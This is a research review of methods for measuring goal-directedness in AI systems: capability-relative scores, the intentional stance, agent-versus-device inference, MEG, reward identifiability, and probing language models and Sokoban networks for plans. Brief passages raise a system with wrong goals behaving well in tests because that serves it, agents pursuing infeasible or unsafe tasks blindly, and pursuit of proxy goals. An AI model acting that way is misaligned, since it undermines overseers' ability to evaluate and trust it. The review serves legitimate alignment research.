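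Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, obtained a similar but less consistent result with five older models and over 1,300 small tasks. Telling the models that a task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced their effort and the quality of their work. Threats, encouragement and offers of money helped some models on some measures. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on models' abilities may come from insufficient effort. But telling a model that there is "no point in trying hard" is close to instructing it not to try. A model that then does less may simply be obeying, and the same applies to the discouraging message that Everitt and colleagues used.

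### Other ways to separate trying from ability

Some researchers avoid estimating ability by making it irrelevant. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) measures propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, with questions easy enough for any of the models it tests to answer. A test for a bias towards red, for instance, might offer a choice between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing more. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does if it holds $200. By varying the amount in the blue pot, a researcher can work out how strong the bias is.

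Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities and capabilities together predicted models' success better than either did alone. This supports the idea that what a system tends to do is separate from what it can do. The four propensities they studied were colour bias, attitude to risk, sociability and willingness to answer questions beyond a model's knowledge, so they have not shown that the method works for goal-directedness. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities so that researchers don't have to invent new ones for each problem.

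Another approach is to judge intention and success separately. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-using agents for what it calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had intended to go ahead and whether it had finished. On average, the agents showed blind intentions in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the tasks, which the paper attributes to limited ability. Scoring intention separately avoids mistaking limited ability for caution, but it relies on a judge to recognise intention from what an agent writes and does. The judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time, so its scores are about as trustworthy as the annotators' judgement of what counts as intending.

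### Where the circularity remains

Comparing success with ability weakens the circular argument. A researcher can no longer infer a goal from a high score alone, because Agent X builds the taller towers but has the lower GD. Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures based on optimal behaviour, such as MEG, can fail to distinguish being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it, and they think the method of Everitt and colleagues could in principle avoid this. One of their examples is a stone that supposedly craves cheese but cannot move. But the stone's actual, random and best achievable results are all the same, so the formula gives 0/0, which leaves open whether the stone has a goal.

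Comparing success with ability doesn't help with systems that get the best possible score. Their actual result is at least as good as any estimate of their ability, so their GD is at least 1 as long as that estimate is above chance. The map agent and the turn agent from the T-shaped maze therefore both have a GD of at least 1, and the circular argument applies to them unchanged. GD can distinguish a system that doesn't use its ability from one that lacks it, but not a system that pursues an outcome from one that has learned a reliable routine.

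Everitt and colleagues recommend tasks that a model can solve only by using its full capabilities. This reduces the number of perfect scores, but a model can still get good scores, short of perfect, by following stored routines. It might measure each block five times because it has learned that routine, whether or not the measurements serve any purpose.

A low GD is ambiguous too, because the method measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that pursued those aims single-mindedly would measure blocks poorly. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it to the way people and animals balance a task against saving energy. They argue that it is still useful to know how motivated a model is to do what it is asked. That is a fair defence for someone choosing an assistant, but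 arguments about loss of control are mostly about goals that nobody put in the prompt.

Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn made a similar choice. They expected that a capable model with goals of its own would also pursue goals given to it, since developers train models to follow instructions, and wrote that their tests would have a major limitation if this were wrong. Even if it is right, a model could be excellent at pursuing assigned goals without having any of its own. Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment gives some reason for caution. They inferred each model's preferences from a long series of choices between outcomes, then offered to fund one outcome if the model's text won a competition. Judges chose text written for a preferred outcome over text written for an unwanted one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had worked harder when asked to, but not for outcomes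 they had consistently chosen.

GD would be more useful for testing the training hypothesis if researchers measured the same model before and after training. Suppose training teaches Agent Y to measure perfectly, and the height of its towers and its estimated ability both rise from 16.0 to 16.8 cm. Its score rises, but its GD stays at 1. If training instead teaches Agent X to take as much care in the full task as in the subtask, its score also rises, and its GD rises from 0.67 to 1. The hypothesis that training makes models more goal-directed could therefore be false even if training raises their scores. Everitt and colleagues left experiments with fine-tuning to future work.

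## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

Capability-relative scores work only for a goal that somebody has assigned. To find unassigned goals, a researcher can watch what a system does and ask which goal would have made its behaviour predictable. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal helps an observer predict the system's behaviour.

### The intentional stance

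This idea comes from Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), where the main example is a person playing against a chess computer. The player could predict the computer's next move from the physical stance, by tracing electrical currents through the machine, or from the design stance, by reading the program and working out what it will do if nothing breaks. Both methods would take far too long, so in practice the player takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance. They look for the best move for someone who knows the position and wants to win, and expect the computer to make it.

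In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The prediction can be useful without being exact. Most chess positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so the observer can expect one of those.

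On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is just being a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. This seems to include far too much, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict that it would stay put without supposing that it has a desire. Attributing a goal has to improve on the predictions that an observer could make without it, and later researchers have tried to quantify the improvement.

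Dennett also considers Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement without mentioning goals. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, so it doesn't follow that people have goals only for less clever observers. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

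The method is also circular, as Dennett admits. An observer infers a mouse's desires from its behaviour and beliefs, but infers its beliefs from its behaviour and desires. Dennett bases these inferences on regularities of behaviour, the creature's needs, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. For an AI system, the obvious substitute for natural selection is training. But assuming that training has designed a system well for pursuing its reward means assuming most of the training hypothesis. Anyone testing that hypothesis therefore has to rely on the behaviour alone.

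### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An agent, in their terms, is a system described by the function it optimises, and a device is one described by a rule that links inputs to outputs. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

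M_agent is the probability of the observed actions under each candidate goal, averaged over the goals according to their weights. M_device is the corresponding average over input-output rules.

They tested this on a simulated grid where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes a best move with probability 1 − ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so it covers agents that make mistakes as well as perfect ones.

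Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor, which takes it towards the red balloon by the shortest route and away from the other three. The chance that an agent pursuing the red balloon makes ten best moves in a row, averaged over ε, is 1/11. Red is one of four equally weighted goals, so M_agent is about 1/44, or 0.023. A device faces the same situation ten times, and its probability of moving right every time is, by the formula, 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If the observer had listed 100 equally weighted goals, and the run fitted only one of them, M_agent would be 1/1,100 and the probability would fall to 21%, even though the triangle's behaviour would be the same.

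The results below are negative log probabilities. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
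| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changes target on the way, model allows switching | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Changes target on the way, model forbids switching | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. A test of efficiency would give it a low score, but the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon. A long, difficult journey offers more opportunities for a goal to improve predictions, even if the traveller makes mistakes.

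Whether the path with a change of target looks like an agent's or a device's depends on whether the observer allows for changes of mind. Random movement fits neither description, but the calculation allows only these two, so "device" may mean only that none of the listed goals helped predict the movement.

On this approach, a system can count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

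### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much a goal improves prediction, without deciding whether the system is an agent. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function U, which assigns a number to outcomes as a reward function does. To predict what a system pursuing U would do, they consider every level of success that some policy could achieve, since even an incompetent system can have a goal. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, called the "maximum entropy" policy. This choice avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does on U.

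For a single decision, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the system pursues U. At β = 0 it acts at random, as β grows it nearly always takes the best action, and when β is negative it favours the worst. MEG is the predictive advantage over random guessing at whichever β works best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1/k) ) ]

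Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β the predicted one, k the number of available actions, and E_π the average over situations and actions that arise under π. The sum runs over all the system's decisions.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

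1. The predicted chance of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). It equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69, and this β gives the best predictions.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's actual moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69.
4. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one decision between two actions. The same calculation gives the following values for other mice.

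| Gets the cheese | MEG towards cheese |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always does, because a mouse doesn't avoid cheese so reliably by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a researcher could score such cases negatively instead.

Researchers often don't know which utility function to try. For example, they may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what way. They can choose some target variables, such as measures of those preferences, and take the highest MEG for any utility function that depends on them. With cheese as the only target, the options are effectively wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For larger problems, the method trains a neural network to represent the utility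 function, adjusting it until the predictions of behaviour stop improving. This search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in *CliffWorld*, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and 30% of the time the wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. As the researchers raised the share of a policy's actions replaced with random ones from 10% to 90%, its MEG for this reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and its MEG for the best utility function a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

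They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares along each edge | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, but optimal behaviour was weaker evidence of a goal when the goal was larger, since more policies do well on an easy task. The second column of scores stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. With a single goal square, the network predicted behaviour less well than the actual reward did, so its search had not found the best utility function.

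### How far this avoids the circle

With either measure, researchers no longer have to judge whether a system has a goal by its success at the designer's task. A triangle that goes straight to a balloon other than the one its designer intended counts as an agent. MEG, unlike a raw score, also accounts for how easy the task was. Trained systems can also fail to count as agents. If training had produced only triangles that run in circles, Orseau and colleagues' method would classify them all as devices.

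The measure becomes circular again if the researcher considers only the reward used in training. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy has the highest possible MEG for a utility function if it is the only policy that is optimal for that function. Successful training would therefore guarantee a high MEG for the training reward in any task with a single best policy, regardless of how the trained system worked internally. In the cheese example, MEG for cheese depends only on how often the mouse gets the cheese, so it is the test score on a different scale.

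Another difficulty is that MEG's baseline is random guessing, whereas the rival explanation for a trained system's success is usually a set of stored responses. The map agent and the turn agent from the T-shaped maze behave identically when the cheese is always on the left, so they have the same MEG for every utility function. Moving the cheese at random separates them. The turn agent still goes left every time, so it gets the cheese half the time and its MEG for cheese is zero. However, its MEG for reaching the left arm is 0.69, so a researcher who included that outcome among the targets would still find it as goal-directed as possible.

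Orseau and colleagues have a better baseline, since their devices are stored responses. But they had to decide what a device can sense and remember. A device that knew its position on the grid could store a complete route to a balloon. In the most general version of their theory, devices include every possible computer program, including planners. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of a planning program to the description of its goal, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. The comparison is informative only if the observer restricts what devices can do.

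### Too many goals fit

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. So for any fixed behaviour, including running in circles, an observer who considers every possible goal can find one that predicts it perfectly.

One solution is to give complicated goals less weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2^−L for a description L bits long. In the *Taxi* game, listing one of six actions for each of 500 states takes about 1,290 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those actions has to contain the whole list, so its weight is about 2^−1,290, and it explains the behaviour no better than a device that stores the same list. "Deliver the passenger" is far shorter, so it can be the better explanation even of a taxi that sometimes takes a wrong turn. Xu and Rivera deal with the problem by comparing URS with UPS, which involves counting how many random reward functions lead to a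 policy. MEG deals with it by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. If a researcher includes them, every policy with one definite action per state gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

Even among reasonable goals, several may fit the same behaviour equally well. This is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, including that of an agent with a real goal. They distinguish harmless ambiguity, such as whether every reward is doubled, from ambiguity that an experimenter can remove by watching the agent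 in other environments. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), observing behaviour in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a set of observations is enough.

Such results rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Arghal and colleagues list some strong ones: the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent maximises utility and generalises perfectly. They think these are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

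Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help identify its goal without an assumption about how rational it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese and plan well, hate cheese and always choose what it likes least, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

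Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal either. "Hates cheese and plans backwards" is barely longer than "wants cheese and plans well", since it only reverses both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, because human planning is full of particular biases, an accurate account of what someone wants and how they fall short will be more complicated than one of these absurd alternatives. The observer has to add assumptions that cannot come from the observations alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

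Both measures of goal-directedness make such an assumption by fixing the planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues suppose that agents make mistakes at random, and MacDermott and colleagues suppose that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer than those that lose less. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of a problem here than for attempts to learn what people want, because MEG is the same for a utility function and its opposite. The mouse therefore gets the same score whether it loves cheese or hates it and picks the worst actions for avoiding it. The fixed routine is more of a problem, since it is the same case as the turn agent.

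### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

An inferred goal is most useful if it predicts what a system will do in untested situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much an observer can predict about such situations, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the AI always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model gives the right probabilities for the effects of its actions in training. The observer knows the utility function and has unlimited data from training, but cannot see the model.

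Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients had that level. All of them did well on A, and half did well on B. The training data contain nothing on how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. At that level, A could therefore work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI might believe that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match the training data exactly but lead to opposite choices.

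With more relevant data, the observer can make better predictions. If 90% of the training patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same results, A would work for 90% to 100% and B for 45% to 55%, so the AI would have to choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a known change of this kind, and show that data from several environments narrow the range further.

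It has been proved that if an AI learns that something about the world has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any action it might take, however much of its past behaviour they have seen. Behaviour also can't show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the common sense that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. But an observer can use behaviour to put bounds on how much harm the AI believes it causes.

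The results so far assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. But the AI may have learned to pursue a stand-in that was correlated with the intended utility in training. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they again can't rule anything out from the AI's past behaviour. Knowing that the stand-in is present at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy allows the observer to set some limits, but in the medical example these are so wide that the AI might consider A worse than B by up to 64 points.

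The theorems limit what an observer can be certain of, but one who thinks some models of the world more likely than others can still make reasonable guesses. They also show a limit to MEG as evidence about loss of control, which mostly concerns unfamiliar situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

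### Is there an objective fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They support this with awkward cases, mostly variations on the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest case is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random is also optimal, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any utility function the system cannot affect. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random way to achieve it is to act completely at random. The predicted policy is then the same as the baseline, so the difference between them is zero.

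Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result in a footnote but object that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so a mouse searching desperately for cheese gets the same score as one with no interest in it. They are right, and this would be a serious flaw if zero meant that there was no goal. But MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter would need a grid that contains cheese to test whether the mouse likes it.

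In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof covers this case, because whether it applies depends on what counts as affecting the utility. The mouse's moves lead to different states on the way, but the proof still applies because it needs only that every policy has the same expected utility. MEG for ending up in the black hole is therefore zero. If the experimenter also includes the side from which the mouse falls in as a variable, a mouse that always goes left gets a positive score for that variable. The two scores are consistent because they concern different goals, but they show that the score depends on which variables the experimenter chooses.

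Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. An experimenter can often separate two descriptions by creating a situation where they predict different actions, such as by offering the mouse a different cheese. But there will always be further distinctions to test, and the environment can affect which description fits best. In *CliffWorld*, a utility function for the nearest goal squares fitted better than one for the whole goal region, but perhaps only because those squares were closer.

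Dennett would not expect a final answer. He uses the example of someone who orders baked beans and is asked how many to show that language often forces people to state desires more exact than the ones they had. If two interpretations of a person are about equally good and better than all others, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right. AI researchers usually only need to distinguish between descriptions when the difference matters. It matters a great deal whether a system wants to finish its task or to keep running, but much less whether it wants to finish by noon or by one o'clock.

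Rajcic and Søgaard's last case has two mice in the same grid, each reacting to the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, and so on. The causal diagram for this case contains loops, which the models behind MEG don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

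Separating the moves in time partly solves this problem. A mouse can react only to what the other has already done, so the diagram no longer has loops. If the second mouse's way of responding stays fixed, the experimenter can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate MEG as usual. Moving away from the cheese would then count as pursuing it whenever the bluff works. This approach fails if both mice keep adapting to each other, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such cases soon require too much computation. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their method may be impractical for large problems, even with only one agent. But as Rajcic and Søgaard recognise, this difficulty does not show that there is nothing to measure.

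Rajcic and Søgaard's general thesis is right in that the numbers depend on the candidate goals, the baseline and the assumed kind of rationality, as the triangle that changed its target shows. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". But Rajcic and Søgaard go too far when they write that researchers who probe for intentional behaviour "will of course find instances of it". The triangle running in circles could have looked like an agent, but it didn't. Once an observer has fixed the model, the behaviour determines the result, so another observer with the same model will get the same result.

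### Simulations, and uses for a relative measure

Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers stop trying to detect goals and instead watch how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations, preferably with several agents. They compare this to training pilots in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Researchers would vary the conditions and record features such as persistence, sensitivity to norms and intervention in the environment. The proposal draws on biology, including an experiment in which mice appeared to learn how far they had progressed through a task without having to represent its goal explicitly.

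Simulations would suit the two mice well, because the researcher can let them interact without solving the game and can collect the varied observations that help to separate one goal from another. But an observer still has to decide what to count as persistence, since persistence is always towards something. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves raise the practical objection that the ways people use AI agents keep changing, so a simulation that matches present use may soon be out of date.

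They don't reject measures like MEG as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. A relative measure is good enough for many comparisons. For example, a developer could keep the environment, target variables and baseline the same while measuring a system at several points during training. The absolute scores would still depend on those choices, but a rise could not come from changing them. A test of the training hypothesis should include candidate goals besides the training reward, and its baseline should include the stored responses that training might produce.

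The measure can also reveal goals that nobody intended. If a recommender's choices are much easier to predict by assuming that its goal is to make users more extreme, its developers have good reason to investigate, whether or not they think a recommender can really want anything. They can test the inferred goal by using it to predict the recommender's choices for new users. If the predictions fail, the goal was probably only a summary of the data they already had.

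## The view that the goal must be found inside the system

The map agent and the turn agent behave the same way in their usual maze, but someone who inspected their internals could tell them apart, because only the map agent contains a record of where the cheese is. On the view that goals are internal, this difference means that the map agent has a goal and the turn agent doesn't, so evidence about goals has to include evidence about how a system works inside.

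A researcher can also tell the two agents apart by moving the cheese, but only after thinking of that change. With a more complicated system, nobody may think of the situation that reveals the difference until the system is in use. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goals could behave well in tests because doing so was useful to it.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They illustrate this with PlaNet, an agent with separate learned components for estimating the present state, predicting the next state, and predicting reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and favours those with the highest predicted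 reward. If its reward component has learned to recognise some outcome reliably, that outcome is its goal.

This matters for repairing an agent as well as for classifying it. When an agent of this kind fails in a new setting, better predictions will help if its predictions were bad, but if its reward component favours the wrong outcome, they will make it more effective at pursuing that outcome. Most trained systems, however, are single networks without labelled components, and Ngo and colleagues called it an open question to what extent such networks plan towards goals of their own.

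### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for the relevant parts in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as text, with one symbol per square, and reasons in writing before picking each move. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

Arghal and colleagues' probe takes the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square contains a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. Running it on every square produces a decoded map of the grid. According to their poster, a non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, got between 69% and 75% of squares right, depending on grid size. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got between 20% and 39%. On the largest grids, the non-linear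 probe got 69% right and the linear probe got 39%.

The researchers' comparison can't establish their conclusion that the model encodes the map non-linearly. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the square's coordinates. For any one grid, the activations are the same whichever square the researcher asks about, so they contribute the same amount for every square. The probe therefore can't use them to locate the goal, even if they encode its position linearly. A linear probe with separate weights for each square would be a fairer test.

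The decoded maps are also blurry. On the largest grids, the probe correctly labelled the goal square 87% of the time, but it labelled about a dozen squares per grid as the goal, and only 7% of those labels were correct. Its single best guess was exactly right on 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, although the average guess was less than two squares off. Some of this blur may come from the probe itself, because the researchers repeated the rare labels in its training data until they were as common as the others, which tends to make a probe label too many squares as the goal.

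After the model finished reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the model has largely switched from representing the layout of the grid to representing its next move.

### Scoring actions against the decoded map

A wrong move can be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about where things are. If the goal is directly above the agent but the agent places it above and to the left, moving left is wrong in the real grid but right on the agent's map. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step, took the most likely squares for the agent and the goal, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88% in fairly open grids and 37% in the most maze-like ones.

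They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Showing this would be an important advance on scoring by success, because it would credit an agent that pursues its goal well with bad information. But if inaccurate beliefs explain the failures, the decoded map should predict the agent's moves better than the real grid does, and it doesn't. Across grid sizes, about 87% of moves were right in the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. Their figures for the largest grids imply roughly the following breakdown of every 1,000 moves.

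| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the real grid | 656 | 131 |
| Wrong in the real grid | 128 | 85 |

Switching to the decoded map makes 128 wrong moves right and 131 right moves wrong. On the smallest grids, the corresponding numbers are about 13 and 86. The model evidently contains more information about the grid than the probe can decode. Chance must also account for part of the 57.9%, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map, including one with random errors. Scoring the same moves on maps with random errors of similar size would measure that part.

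Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to using a single best guess, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. This is weak support, because allowing more positions makes it harder for any move to count as wrong.

### Reading a plan from a language model

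A system that plans should also contain information about its later moves. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder on 3,000 of the model's runs to predict the next ten moves from activations at three positions in the text. The decoder had to predict all ten moves at once. If it had predicted them one at a time, it could have continued a pattern in its own earlier predictions, such as "right, right", and the resulting plan would have come partly from the decoder instead of the model.

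The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it and 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. Using these, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

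To check that the decoder wasn't solving the mazes itself, the researchers varied its size. A larger decoder should be better at solving mazes, but decoders with four layers did not consistently beat those with two. This is reassuring, though a large decoder may also do badly because 3,000 runs are too few to train it.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer sequences, because paths through a grid often run straight. If the model continued in the same direction 70% of the time (an invented figure), a decoder that guessed one direction at random and repeated it would get all five moves right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or about 6%, of cases. An accuracy of 7.3% therefore need not mean that the model had a plan beyond its next move.

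Even a perfect decoder would not show whether the model uses the information. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or goal and had no best move in common. They kept only pairs in which the model had chosen a best move on both grids. If a patched activation carries the information that the model acts on, the model should switch to a best move for the grid the activation came from.

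Patching a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once always changed it. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so patching did not simply disrupt the model. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over many layers. But copying every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so the change in move is unsurprising. The experiment is no evidence that the map that the probe read from a single layer guides the model's behaviour.

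### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The causal evidence is better for smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they had no built-in component for predicting the effects of moves. They perform several rounds of computation before each move, and their activations form a grid that matches the board.

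Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square, the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these directions formed routes linking boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

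For the causal test, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then changed the agent's activations using the vectors the probes had learned for each answer. They added the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction leading into it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They compared the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length.

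| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the gap was large in most columns. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. The agent then had to follow the rest of that route and solve the level, which is more than a single forced turn would achieve. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the agent replaced a decoded route that ran into a problem.

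Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar experiments on difficult standard levels. Changing the activations that encoded a box's direction changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time. The interventions tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box, and the figure rose to 82.5% when an intervention counted as a success if it worked for any of the three alternative directions. Once the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like the recovery from disruption that Soares has in mind, and the network can't have met this kind of disruption in training. However, a network that responded afresh to each board would also recover.

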